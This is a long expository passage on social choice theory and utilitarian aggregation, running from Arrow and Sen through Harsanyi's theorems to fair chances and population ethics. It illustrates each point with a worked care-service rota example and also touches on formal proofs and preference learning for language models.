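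Sen proved in 1970 that knowing how large each person's own gains are doesn't help if we still cannot compare them with anyone else's. Roberts explains that comparing the sizes of one person's gains takes at least three options, such as when we compare the step from B to C with the step from C to A, but binary independence restricts the rule to two options at a time. With only two options, the rule can use only which one gives a person higher utility.

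Arrow held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", so he saw no further information to add to preference rankings. Sen took the theorem to show that a planner needs more information than rankings contain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Arrow's restriction is plausible for elections, because voters can usually supply only rankings, but that someone judging how well off people would be under different policies may be justified in using more information.

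### Comparable gains and losses

If we can compare one person's gains with another's losses, but not their levels of welfare, utilitarianism becomes possible. It is the only possible rule if we also require anonymity and strong Pareto, a result Morreau and Weymark credit to d'Aspremont and Gevers's 1977 paper. Roberts explains that without anonymity, the possible rules are weighted sums, in which some people's utilities can count for more than others'.

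The two-person case takes a few lines. Suppose that the lists (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*) have the same sum, so *a* + *b* = *c* + *d*. Since levels are not comparable, we may add a different constant to each person's utilities. Subtract *a* from the first person's and *d* from the second's:

- (*a*, *b*) becomes (0, *b* − *d*).
- (*c*, *d*) becomes (*c* − *a*, 0).

The sums were equal, so *b* − *d* = *c* − *a*, and the two new lists are mirror images. Anonymity ranks them as equally good. The shift was allowed, so the original lists are equally good too. For example, subtracting 9 from the first entries and 4 from the second turns (9, 1) and (6, 4) into (0, −3) and (−3, 0).

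Now suppose that (*a*, *b*) has the larger sum. Adding half the difference between the sums to each person's welfare in (*c*, *d*) gives a new pair with the same sum as (*a*, *b*), so the new pair and (*a*, *b*) are equally good. The new pair is also better than (*c*, *d*) for both people. Hence (*a*, *b*) is better than (*c*, *d*).

Blackorby and colleagues extend the argument to any number of people by repeatedly sorting both lists from highest to lowest, which anonymity allows, and subtracting the smaller of the two numbers at each position from both. For example, suppose client one in rota A gives 3 units to client three. The sorted lists before and after the transfer are (9, 9, 1) and (9, 6, 4). Subtracting 9, 6 and 1 leaves (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3), which are equally good by anonymity. Their version of the theorem also has weaker assumptions than the original. It requires only weak Pareto,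 and the rule must ignore shifts in each person's zero but need not ignore changes of unit.

The theorem does not refute the view that we should help the worst off. Someone who holds that view would object to the transfer's counting for nothing, but applying the view requires comparing people's welfare levels, and the theorem assumes that this can't be done. Without such comparisons, nobody can say that client three was worse off than client one to begin with. Anyone who thinks we can tell that a client at 1 is worse off than a client at 9 has no reason to accept invariance under separate shifts.

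Blackorby and colleagues also offer an argument that makes no assumption about missing information. Its premise, which they call incremental equity, is that if one person's utility is going to change by a given amount, it makes no difference whose. Together with weak Pareto, this implies ranking outcomes by the sum of utilities. The premise is openly a moral claim, which is an improvement, but it is very close to the conclusion. It requires that giving a unit of utility to client one be exactly as good as giving it to client three, which prioritarians deny.

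### Comparable levels

Suppose instead that we can say who is better off than whom, but not by how much. Consider two people and the lists (4, 6) and (3, 100). The first person is worse off in both and prefers the first list, while the second person prefers the other. All that survives rescaling is the order 3 < 4 < 6 < 100. Since one increasing function can turn those four numbers into any other four in the same order, the rule has to treat every conflict of this shape alike. Either the worse-off person always wins or the better-off person always does. (Ties are impossible, because both people prefer (3.5, 101) to (3, 100), so the two can't both be equal to (4, 6).)

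A condition called minimal equity determines whether the better-off or the worse-off person has priority. It requires only that there be at least one conflict of this kind in which the rule doesn't strictly favour the better-off person. Because all such conflicts are decided the same way, a single case is enough to give the worse-off person priority in every one, even when the better-off person would lose 94 units. Leximin is extreme because it lacks information about the sizes of gains and losses, not because it rests on an extreme moral premise.

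With more than two people, we also need separability, which lets us settle a conflict between two people while ignoring the rest. Roberts reports that without separability, comparable levels and anonymity lead to rules that judge an outcome by the welfare of whoever holds one fixed position in the welfare ranking, such as the median. The equity condition then selects maximin from these rules. Maximin is not separable, because it ranks (1, 9, 9) and (1, 2, 2) as equally good but prefers (10, 9, 9) to (10, 2, 2), even though the choice doesn't affect the first person in either case.

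In 1978, Deschamps and Gevers proved the central theorem for the case in which levels, gains and losses are all comparable. With three or more people, anonymity, strong Pareto, separability and minimal equity allow only two kinds of rule: leximin, and rules that rank outcomes by the utilitarian sum whenever the sums differ. If only levels are comparable, the second kind is ruled out, as the square-root column of the table illustrates, and only leximin remains.

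### Separability and continuity

Leximin fails continuity: it ranks (1, 9, 9) above (1, 1, 1), but lowering the worst-off person's 1 in the first list by any amount at all, however small, reverses the ranking. If we insist on continuity and make no assumption that any information is missing, then for three or more people anonymity, strong Pareto and separability together yield exactly the rules of the form

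*W(u)* = *g(u₁)* + … + *g(uₙ)*, with *g* continuous and increasing.

Blackorby and colleagues call this family generalised utilitarianism. It contains the plain sum, the prioritarian sums, and sums whose *g* curves the other way and favours the better off. The proof relies on results by Gérard Debreu and W. M. Gorman. A continuous ranking can be represented by a numerical score, and if every subgroup is separable from the rest, that score can be written as a sum with one term per person. Anonymity then requires each term to be the same function of that person's welfare.

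So a great deal depends on separability. Blackorby and colleagues derive it from a premise that sounds much weaker: the welfare of people who are already dead, and whose lives are the same under every option, should not affect what we choose now. They add a version of Pareto indifference on which dates of birth and lengths of life don't matter once each person's lifetime welfare is fixed. We can then imagine moving any unaffected person into the distant past without making either option better or worse. That person's welfare is now irrelevant to the choice, and since the move changed neither option's value, it must have been irrelevant before the move too. A defender of rank-weighted sums, such as Buchak, could reject the premise about the dead, because if relative position matters, it's unclear why being worse off than the dead shouldn't count.

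Information invariance narrows the generalised family again. Eric Maskin proved in 1978 that if levels, gains and losses are comparable but the scale has no fixed zero or unit, the plain sum is the only member left. The others are ruled out because each curved *g* depends on a zero or a unit. Adding up powers of utility, such as square roots, gives the same ranking after a change of unit but not always after a change of zero, as happened when the rota scale ran from 10 to 20. Adding up −*e*^(−*u*), where *e* is about 2.718, gives the same ranking if the same constant is added to every utility, but not always after a change of unit. It ranks B first on the scale from 0 to 10 but C first if the same scale runs from 0 to 1.

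The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists prioritarianism, in its power form, among the rules that need a fixed zero. Blackorby and colleagues think that the sum has an important advantage within the family because it needs less information. This is an advantage for someone with poor data, but it is a weak argument that the sum is morally right, because needing information that is hard to get doesn't make a moral theory mistaken.

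### Rights and other facts about an outcome

Sen's best-known objection to this approach concerns rights. In a story that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, two people, Lewd and Prude, have a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, which at most one of them will read. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it than have nobody read it. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than have Lewd read it. Suppose each person has the right to decide whether to read the book if the other isn't going to. Then Lewd's reading it is better than nobody's reading it, and nobody's reading it is better than Prude's reading it. But both prefer Prude's reading it to Lewd's, so weak Pareto implies that Prude's reading it is better than Lewd's, and the ranking is circular. Sen proved that no rule with an unrestricted domain can avoid such circles while respecting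 weak Pareto and giving at least two people a right of this kind.

One reply is to exclude "meddlesome" preferences about other people's private lives, which means giving up unrestricted domain. Another is that Sen's condition captures rights badly. Welfarists can also reply by taking utility, as Blackorby and colleagues do, to measure how good a person's life is for that person, without assuming that this matches what the person wants. Lewd's reading a novel next door may then make Prude's life no worse. This seems right about the story, but it doesn't help a designer who uses whatever preferences people express as inputs to a formula. A welfarist also has to accept that nothing bad has happened when a violation of rights makes nobody's life go worse.

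A designer might therefore give up the Pareto principles and add a bonus for respecting rights. Roberts shows that this requires more knowledge of welfare. Suppose B gets a bonus of 3 because the clients chose it themselves, so it beats A by 20 to 19. If welfare were measured from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10 and the bonus stayed at 3, A would win by 190 to 173. The bonus makes sense only if the units of welfare have a fixed meaning, so that someone can say how many of them a right is worth. Roberts argues that when levels, gains and losses are comparable but the units have no fixed meaning, facts other than welfare can enter only by changing how much weight each person's utility gets. If only gains and losses are comparable, these facts cannot be combined with welfare at all.

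### How much the comparisons allow

Roberts argues that being able to compare people's utility levels, gains and losses provides less information than economists tend to think. Suppose a rule ranks (10, 10) and (8, 14) as equally good. Halving all the distances from 10 gives (10, 10) and (9, 12), and doubling them gives (10, 10) and (6, 18). Both rescalings are allowed, so the rule must rank all of these lists as equally good. It therefore can't penalise large inequalities proportionally more than small ones. Adding a constant to everyone's utility must also leave the ranking unchanged, so the ranking can't depend on whether a whole society is rich or destitute. Utilitarianism and maximin satisfy both constraints, but each constraint rules out a large range of moderate views.

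Roberts also found a gap in the usual account of the sum. When we move from A to B, client three gains 4 units and the other two lose 3 each. If we know only the order of these differences, we can tell that client three's gain is larger than either loss, but not whether it is larger than both together. He proves that rules restricted to the order of differences between the two options being compared can only add up the utilities of two fixed people and ignore everyone else. The sum avoids this restriction because other options help to fix the numbers. Suppose client one would be at 3 under another rota, D. Client one's drop from B to D would be the same size as client two's drop from A to B, so client one's drop from A to D would equal the two losses combined, and we could compare it with client three's gain. The usual form of binary independence permits this, because the other options have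 already helped to fix the utilities before the rule receives them.

Roberts's remedy is to ask why a comparison is missing. We can't supply a comparison that is meaningless, but if it is merely unavailable, we can estimate it or rank only the options whose order doesn't depend on it. Sen developed this last approach, using the example that Nero's gain from the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the combined losses of all the other Romans. It also works for the rotas. Suppose a unit on one client's scale might be worth more than a unit on another's, but less than one and a half times as much. In the worst case for A, client three's units are the large ones, so moving from B to A brings a loss of less than 4 × 1.5 = 6 and a gain of 3 + 3 = 6. A is still better than B, and the same calculation puts A above C and C above B, so a utilitarian could rank all three rotas without knowing exactly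 how the clients' units compare.

### Changes of scale and changes of welfare

If every utility in a profile doubles, everyone may have become twice as well off, or someone may have halved the unit of measurement. Information invariance is reasonable if only the unit has changed, but it is a substantive moral restriction if people's welfare has changed. Sen pointed out in 1977 that the standard framework can't distinguish these cases.

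Morreau and Weymark give an example of a rule that this excludes. Suppose two people's utilities are (40, 70) in *x* and (50, 50) in *y*, and that 25 is the least anyone should have. The rule adds up utilities if everyone reaches the minimum in both options, and otherwise applies maximin. Everyone reaches it here, so *x* wins by 110 to 100. Then a disaster halves everyone's welfare, giving (20, 35) and (25, 25). Someone in *x* is now below the minimum, so *y* wins. Now suppose we record the situation after the disaster in units half the size. The numbers return to (40, 70) and (50, 50), and the minimum becomes 50. The verdict should still be *y*, since only the unit has changed, but binary independence requires *x*, because the utilities are the same as before the disaster.

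Their solution is to make the scale part of the input, so that a rule receives both the numbers and what they mean. Binary independence then applies only between profiles on the same scale, and invariance only to real changes of scale. This would be good practice in a program, like storing "40 years" instead of just "40". However, a designer may then choose any ranking that meets the other conditions on one scale, and invariance merely translates it to the other scales. The uniqueness theorems therefore no longer show that the sum is the only possible rule when gains and losses are comparable. The standard framework would also allow the same threshold rule if one meaningful scale were fixed for good, but that would drop the theorems' starting assumption that information about the scale is missing.

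### Whether comparisons are necessary

Many economists in the 1970s concluded from Arrow's theorem that a rule must either compare people's welfare or be dictatorial. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (Baccelli, 2022) examines two rules that appear to do neither. The Borda count gives each option a point for every option a person ranks below it. For the rotas, the totals are 4 for A, 3 for C and 2 for B. Relative utilitarianism rescales each person's utilities so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1, then adds them up. Its totals are 2 for A, 1.5 for C and 1 for B. Changing the zero or unit of one client's scale affects neither result.

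Both rules violate binary independence. Suppose the service adds a rota D = (0, 0, 3), which is much worse for clients one and two than any other option. The difference between A and B becomes small on their rescaled scores, while client three's scores don't change. Relative utilitarianism now gives B 2.33, C 2.17, A 2 and D 0.5, so adding an option that nobody would choose has moved the best rota from A to B.

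Nash welfare satisfies binary independence without being dictatorial. It requires positive utilities and a fixed zero on each person's scale, but no assumption linking one person's unit to another's.

The traditional claim is therefore false as its supporters stated it. Baccelli argues that a broader version holds, because each of these rules still compares something across people. The Borda count compares how many options each person ranks below a given one, relative utilitarianism compares fractions of each person's range, and Nash welfare compares proportional gains. Fleurbaey and Hammond had dismissed the broader claim as not very profound, on the grounds that even choosing a dictator involves comparing something. Baccelli replies that giving up independence helps because it makes such comparisons possible, so presenting it as an alternative to them is misleading.

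Baccelli leaves open whether any of these comparisons is a good one, which is the harder question for a designer. Relative utilitarianism gives the same total weight to a client who would be slightly inconvenienced by the choice of rota and a client whose ability to go on living at home depends on it. Rescaling everyone's answers to run from 0 to 1 involves judging that everyone has the same amount at stake, though it can look like just a technical step for tidying up data.

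## What does Harsanyi's theorem prove, and does it establish utilitarianism?

The theorems that rely on limits to what we can compare between people single out the sum of welfare only by making claims about missing information. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi instead derived the sum from assumptions about how a rational person chooses between risky options. Earlier utilitarians had done little to defend adding up welfare. According to *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025), Mill and Sidgwick argued for utilitarianism but took this step for granted.

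### Utility from choices under risk

A lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a ranking of lotteries can be turned into numbers if it meets four axioms:

- **Completeness:** of any two lotteries, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity:** if *p* is at least as good as *q*, and *q* at least as good as *r*, then *p* is at least as good as *r*.
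- **Independence:** mixing *p* and *q* with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change how they rank.
- **Continuity:** if *p* is better than *q* and *q* is better than *r*, then some mixture of *p* and *r* is better than *q*, and some other mixture of them is worse.

The theorem is that any such ranking has a utility function *u* for which one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. Only the zero and unit of *u* are arbitrary.

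The proof constructs the numbers from probabilities. Client three from the care service does best under rota B and worst under rota A, with C in between. The proof sets *u*(B) = 1 and *u*(A) = 0. It then sets *u*(C) = *s*, where *s* is the probability at which C for certain is exactly as good for this client as a gamble with chance *s* of B and A otherwise. The axioms guarantee that there is exactly one such probability.

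Suppose C is as good as a 0.6 chance of B, so its utility is 0.6, and consider a coin flip between C and B. Independence lets us replace C with that 0.6 chance, so the flip is as good as a 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8 chance of B. The flip's utility is therefore 0.8, which is also its expected utility.

### What a computer has checked

Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, proved the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The code covers lotteries over a finite set of outcomes. It proves that the utility function exists and is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. It also proves that the textbook version of independence is equivalent to a version with separate clauses for "better" and "equally good". The proof does not show that any person or machine satisfies the axioms. Li notes that independence is often the most controversial axiom and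 that experiments have found people violating it.

Li also presents the code as a foundation for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. This part is largely definitions, and some don't match their comments. A condition meant to make an AI avoid catastrophes requires only that, for any lottery with some chance of catastrophe, some lottery is at least as good. An AI that ranked catastrophe first would pass, because every lottery is at least as good as itself. A condition meant to make the AI defer to people seems to be reversed. If we read human and AI rankings in the same order, it makes the AI rank *p* at least as high as *q* when people rank *q* at least as high as *p*.

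Li assumes as an axiom that a reward model fitted to consistent human comparisons has complete and transitive preferences. The function meant to turn someone's preferences into utilities is a placeholder that returns 0 for every outcome. A sample output, in which Apple shares have a utility of 0.85, appears only in a comment beside a disabled command. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from the definitions, but a person still has to read the definitions.

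*A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action* (2026) covers a related theorem that derives a sum of utilities from trade-offs between the components of an option. Like Li's theorem, it is about how to represent preferences numerically and does not determine whose preferences should count.

### The aggregation theorem

In 1955 Harsanyi applied the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms both to individuals and to a planner who judges on everyone's behalf. The aggregation theorem has three premises:

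- Each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the four axioms.
- The planner's ranking of lotteries satisfies them too.
- If two lotteries are equally good for everyone, the planner ranks them as equally good.

The last premise is Pareto indifference, extended from outcomes to lotteries. It follows that the planner's utility function is a weighted sum of the individual ones, plus a constant:

*W(x)* = *a₁u₁(x)* + … + *aₙuₙ(x)* + *b*

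An extra rota, E = (7, 8, 3), shows how the premises produce a sum. In this example, the numbers for A = (9, 9, 1), B = (6, 6, 5), C = (8, 7, 3) and E are von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. A coin flip between A and B gives the clients expected utilities of 7.5, 7.5 and 3, and so does a coin flip between C and E. All three clients are indifferent between the two flips, so the planner must be too, which means that *W*(A) + *W*(B) = *W*(C) + *W*(E). Adding the utilities satisfies this equation, since 19 + 17 = 18 + 18. Adding their square roots does not, because the average score is 7.07 for the flip between A and B and 7.21 for the flip between C and E. A planner who averaged those scores would prefer the second flip, even though the two are equally good for every client.

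D'Aspremont and Gevers set out the general proof, which uses a simple geometric idea. With two people, each lottery can be plotted as a point on a plane, with their expected utilities as its coordinates. Pareto indifference means that the planner can rank lotteries by their points alone. A mixture of two lotteries lies on the straight line between their points. If the two points are equally good, independence makes every point between them equally good, so the planner's lines of equal goodness are straight, whereas a prioritarian's are curved. Mixing all the points on such a straight line with some third point shrinks the line without tilting it, so the lines are also parallel. A ranking with straight, parallel lines of equal goodness is a weighted sum, and the slope gives the ratio of the weights.

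Harsanyi's theorem is true, but his own proof was defective. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain that it relied on an unstated assumption, roughly that any outcome for one person can occur together with any outcome for another. Michael Resnik pointed this out in 1983, and several authors then proved the theorem without the assumption. In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) also say the original proof contains a mistake and sketch a self-contained replacement. They set aside any option whose utilities are fixed by the others, as E's are by A, B and C. The remaining options are varied enough that a weighted sum of individuals' utilities can match any planner's utilities for them. Pareto indifference then forces the planner's utilities for the options set aside to fit the same weights.

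### Positive and equal weights

The assumptions so far allow a weight to be zero or negative. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, explain that Pareto indifference allows a planner to rank one lottery above another even when everyone prefers the other. Strong Pareto, extended to lotteries, rules this out.

The weights may still not be unique. The sum *u₁* + *u₂* + 1.5*u₃* equals 19.5 under all four rotas. Subtracting two thirds of that constant from the plain sum leaves (*u₁* + *u₂*)/3, which ranks the rotas and all lotteries over them as the plain sum does. We could therefore describe the same planner as weighing the clients equally or as ignoring client three. To fix the weights, we need, for each person, a pair of lotteries that differ in value for that person and for nobody else.

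Equal weights need a further argument, because the unit of each person's utility scale is arbitrary. If the planner's score is 2*u₁* + *u₂*, we can double the numbers on the first person's scale and write the same score as an unweighted sum. Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, describes Harsanyi's results as supporting "weighted utilitarian" rules.

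Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal weights by assuming that we can compare welfare levels between people, and applying anonymity to those levels. Absorb the weights into the scales, so that the planner adds Ann's utility to Bob's. Then for any welfare levels *v* and *w*,

*u*_Ann(*w*) + *u*_Bob(*v*) = *u*_Ann(*v*) + *u*_Bob(*w*).

Rearranging shows that the gap between Bob's utility and Ann's is the same at every level of welfare. Their scales therefore differ only by a constant, which does not affect the ranking of options. This is an argument for equal weights, but it requires a comparison of Ann's welfare with Bob's that the theorem does not provide.

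Peitler and Schlag fix the weights without such comparisons. They keep the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, strong Pareto and anonymity, and let an added option change how the others rank only if, for someone, it is better than the best of them or worse than the worst. The result is relative utilitarianism, which sets each person's utility at 0 for their worst option and 1 for their best.

In one of their examples, a monopolist can charge students $20 and adults $35, or charge everyone $30. Moving to the single price cuts the students' total gain from buying the product from $10,000 to $2,500 and raises the adults' from $61,250 to $80,000. Adding up dollars favours the single price. On the rescaled measure, each student's gain falls from 0.25 to about 0.06 and each adult's rises from 0.25 to about 0.33. With equal numbers of students and adults, separate prices score higher on this measure,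 so the choice of weights decides the policy even though the data are the same.

### The impartial observer

Harsanyi had already published a shorter argument in 1953. In it, a rational observer has an equal chance of becoming each member of society and would take on that person's tastes along with their circumstances. Harsanyi held that the observer's preferences are the morally correct ones. With three clients, the observer's expected utility for a rota is one third of the clients' total, or about 6.3 for rota A, 5.7 for B and 6 for C. Ranking rotas by this average gives the same order as ranking them by the sum.

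Rawls later used a similar device, the veil of ignorance, but argued that people behind it would follow maximin, which selects B. Harsanyi instead uses ordinary expected utility theory. His argument also requires the observer to compare life as client one under one rota with life as client three under another, and it leaves open how cautious the observer should be about ending up badly off.

### Whether these utilities measure welfare

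Sen objected in the 1970s that von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities describe how someone ranks risky options and needn't measure how well off that person is. John Weymark developed the objection in detail. When outcomes are certain, a person's utility and welfare must rank them in the same order, but the differences in utility between outcomes needn't match the differences in welfare.

Suppose the rota numbers measure welfare after all, and each client's von Neumann-Morgenstern utility is the square root of that client's welfare. In welfare, C is exactly halfway between A and B for client three. But client three is cautious, and would exchange C for a gamble between B and A only if the chance of B were at least 59%. Every premise of Harsanyi's theorem can hold for these clients. With equal weights, the planner then adds up the square roots of welfare, which is a prioritarian rule, and chooses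 C, whereas a utilitarian would choose A.

Harsanyi's result still shows that attitudes to risk and to inequality must match. If people should be neutral about risks to their own welfare, the planner should be neutral about inequality, and if they should be cautious, the planner should give priority to the worse off. To reach utilitarianism we need a further premise, which Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis: one lottery is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected welfare is at least as high. Broome finds this implausible at first sight. It implies that a coin flip that would either double someone's welfare or reduce it to zero is exactly as good for them as keeping what they have.

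Gustafsson and Kowalczyk defend risk neutrality indirectly. The other premises, together with impartiality, already imply that the same attitude to risk is correct for everyone, and neutrality is the only attitude that treats gains and losses symmetrically. I think a cautious person could just as reasonably take that implication as a reason to doubt the premises.

Harsanyi replied that nothing is gained by refusing to call these numbers welfare while still using them to represent people's interests, and he called doing so an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, concedes that this misses Sen's point but defends Harsanyi on other grounds. Greaves argues that words such as "welfare" had no settled scale before decision theory. People could say that one life went better than another, but "twice as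 much better" had no definite meaning, just as a box "twice the size" of another might have twice the height or twice the volume. Harsanyi chose one reasonable scale, and the utilitarian sum follows when welfare is measured on it.

Other scales bring in their own assumptions. Health economists sometimes ask how many years in poor health are as good as one year in good health, which assumes that the value of a life is the sum of the value of its years. They also ask how many people would have to receive a small benefit to match a large benefit for one person, which already assumes that we should add up welfare across people. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) accepts that a defence of Harsanyi by Broome and Mathias Risse identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but he does not think it settles the dispute.

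Greaves's defence works best for someone who has no prior scale for welfare. A care service that already scores welfare from a questionnaire can't assume that equal steps on its scale correspond to equal steps in von Neumann-Morgenstern utility. It would have to ask clients about gambles to find out whether they do.

### Utilities that never involved a lottery

The same gap appears in work on training language models from people's comparisons of model outputs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify learning the average of users' utilities. They acknowledge in a footnote that these utilities are over fixed outcomes, whereas the theorem concerns lotteries.

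Their model infers the size of a preference from how reliably someone makes the same choice. If a user picks one answer over another 73% of the time, the model assigns the two answers a utility difference of 1. This reliability might track how the user would rank gambles between answers, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it does. This matters because a language model samples its answers at random, and training selects the language model partly by the expected utility of those answers. Training therefore uses these utilities to compare lotteries, although nobody asked the users to compare lotteries.

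### Fair chances

Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a planner who satisfies independence can't care about giving people a fair chance. In d'Aspremont and Gevers's version of the example, a planner has three ways to distribute benefits between identical twins, and a fair coin may affect who gets what:

| Decision | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Coin | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
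| Together | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

The expected total is 1 in each case, so a utilitarian is indifferent between all three. Many people think Coin is better than Fixed because it gives the second twin a chance. But if it is equally good to benefit either twin, independence implies that a coin flip between them is just as good as benefiting either one for certain.

Many people also prefer Together to Coin, because under Together the twins end up equal whichever way the coin lands. Each twin has the same prospects under both, so Pareto indifference rules out this preference. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof of the aggregation theorem relies on this kind of indifference, between a gamble in which two people win or lose together and one in which exactly one of them wins. Anyone who thinks equality of results matters in itself has a reason to reject that step.

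An inequality-averse formula can capture either intuition, depending on when the planner applies it. One such formula is a rank-weighted sum that counts the worse-off twin double. If the planner applies it to the twins' expected utilities, Fixed scores 1 and the other two score 1.5. If the planner applies it to each result and then averages, Together scores 1.5 and the other two score 1. Elchanan Ben-Porath and colleagues suggested averaging the two approaches, which here gives 1 for Fixed, 1.25 for Coin and 1.5 for Together. This average matches both intuitions but violates independence and Pareto indifference for lotteries.

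A machine that valued fair chances would also need to remember past draws. Suppose it flips the coin and the first twin wins. Unless it takes into account that the second twin has already had a chance, it will prefer flipping again to giving the first twin the benefit, and it will have the same preference after every flip. A utilitarian could reply that this history belongs in the description of the outcome, since losing a fair draw may be less bad for someone than being passed over. This reply preserves independence, but only if unfairness affects the twins' welfare.

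### Judging prospects and judging results

Prioritarians face a similar choice about when to apply their formula. Two people can each get 4 for sure, or a coin flip can decide which of them gets 9 and which gets 0. The flip gives each an expected value of 4.5.

| Method | 4 each | Coin flip | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up expected utilities | 8 | 9 | Flip |
| Add up square roots of the results, then average | 4 | 3 | 4 each |
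| Add up square roots of expected utilities | 4 | 4.24 | Flip |

If 4, 9 and 0 are von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, the flip gives both people better prospects. A prioritarian who judges results rejects the flip even though both people prefer it. A prioritarian who judges prospects chooses the flip, as both people would, but knows that either result will score 3, which is worse than the score of 4 without the flip. Summing utilities avoids both problems, which is a serious point in its favour.

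Some prioritarians defend judging gambles by their results. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve argued in 2013 that we should decide as we would with full information. Both people favour the flip only because neither knows who will lose, whereas the planner knows that somebody will end up with 0. This seems a good reason not to treat unanimous agreement as decisive, though judging by results also means refusing a gamble that everyone affected would accept.

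The conflict disappears if the numbers measure welfare and people are as cautious about risk as the planner is about inequality. If each person's utility is the square root of their welfare, the flip gives each of them an expected utility of 1.5 and the sure option gives them 2, so nobody wants the flip. In software, the order of operations can settle the issue without anyone noticing. A program that simulates many possible futures, scores each with a concave welfare function and averages the scores evaluates results.

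### When people disagree about probabilities

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to the outcomes. Suppose instead that Ann thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 80% and Bob thinks it is 20%. They consider a bet in which Ann gains 9 units of utility and Bob loses 11 if it rains, and the reverse if it stays dry. Each expects to gain 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 11 = 5, so strong Pareto implies that taking the bet is better. Yet total utility falls by 2 whether or not it rains, so a planner who adds up utilities has to reject the bet, whatever probability they assign to rain.

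Giving Ann and Bob different weights doesn't solve the general problem. If the planner adds up their expected utilities, each calculated from that person's own probabilities, Ann's utility counts four times as much as Bob's when it rains and a quarter as much when it is dry. No single utility function and probability of rain can produce those weights. Philippe Mongin proved in the 1990s that, when people's beliefs and tastes both differ, a planner generally can't both satisfy the Pareto condition and maximise expected utility.

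According to Peitler and Schlag, utilitarian solutions weaken one of the two requirements. Itzhak Gilboa and colleagues (2004), Florian Brandl (2021) and Franz Dietrich (2021) weakened the Pareto condition. The bet shows why this is attractive, since Ann and Bob agree to it only because they disagree about the weather. Greaves cites a similar argument by Mongin and d'Aspremont, that people have authority over their own tastes but their factual beliefs don't deserve the same deference. A designer who accepts this argument still has to decide whose probabilities the machine should use.

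Yves Sprumont instead relaxed the planner's rationality conditions in 2019, letting the planner's ranking depend on a set of relevant outcomes. Peitler and Schlag object that his theory doesn't determine which outcomes are relevant, so a planner could justify almost any decision by choosing a suitable set.

People may also be unsure of their own preferences, which violates completeness. A client might be torn between a familiar carer and convenient hours. Kurata and Nakamura represent such a person by a set of utility functions, and rank one lottery at least as high as another for that person only if every function in the set does. Earlier work had shown that, under the Pareto principle, each of the planner's utility functions must be a weighted sum of one function from each person. But this result allows the planner to keep just one such sum, which would settle a question the client had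 left open.

Kurata and Nakamura prevent this by adding the condition that the planner must not consider one lottery at least as good as another if nobody else does. If everyone's functions rank some pair of outcomes the same way, the planner then has to keep a weighted sum for every combination of one function from each person. With three clients, each undecided between two utility functions, there are at least eight sums. The planner will therefore often be unable to rank two options, and a machine built this way would need some other rule for deciding what to do.

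## Can the theories be stated for changing or infinite populations?

All the theorems so far assume a fixed list of people, like the care service's three clients, but many public decisions change who will exist. In *Price-Independent Welfare Prescriptions and Population Size*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1997) note that even public-health and infrastructure projects change the population's size.

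The theories describe an outcome by the set of people alive in it and the utility of each. Strong Pareto compares two outcomes only if the same people exist in both. If Cal exists in one outcome but not the other, Cal has no utility in the second, so we can't say that Cal is better or worse off there. Anonymity doesn't help, because it only swaps utilities among people, without changing how many there are. A program that added a million points per living person to the sum of utilities would still rank all outcomes with the same people exactly as the sum does.

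To compare populations of different sizes, we need two welfare levels. The neutral level, which we set to zero, is the welfare of a life on the border between being worth living and not. The critical level is the welfare at which adding a person, without affecting anyone else, makes an outcome neither better nor worse.

### Total, average and critical-level utilitarianism

Utilitarians have extended the sum in three main ways:

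- **Total:** *W* = *u₁* + … + *uₙ*
- **Average:** *W* = (*u₁* + … + *uₙ*) / *n*
- **Critical-level:** *W* = (*u₁* − *c*) + … + (*uₙ* − *c*), for a fixed critical level *c*

The total view is the critical-level view with *c* = 0. On the average view, the critical level is the average itself. The three views agree when the number of people is fixed, but they can disagree sharply when it varies.

| Population | Total | Average | Critical level 2 |
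|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people at 10 | 100 | 10 | 80 |
| 1,000 people at 1 | 1,000 | 1 | −1,000 |

The total view ranks a thousand people whose lives are barely worth living above ten people with very good lives. This is an instance of what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that however good the lives in a population are, some larger population of lives barely worth living is better. The populations needn't be enormous. As Sakamoto (2025) points out in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, 101 people at welfare level 1 have more total welfare than ten people at level 10.

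The average view avoids this but has its own problem, which Sakamoto illustrates by adding people to the ten people at welfare level 10. Adding a hundred people at 1 lowers the average to about 1.8, while adding one person at −1 lowers it only to 9. On the average view, it is therefore better to add the person whose life is not worth living, which philosophers call the sadistic conclusion. If everyone is at −10, adding someone at −5 is even an improvement on this view.

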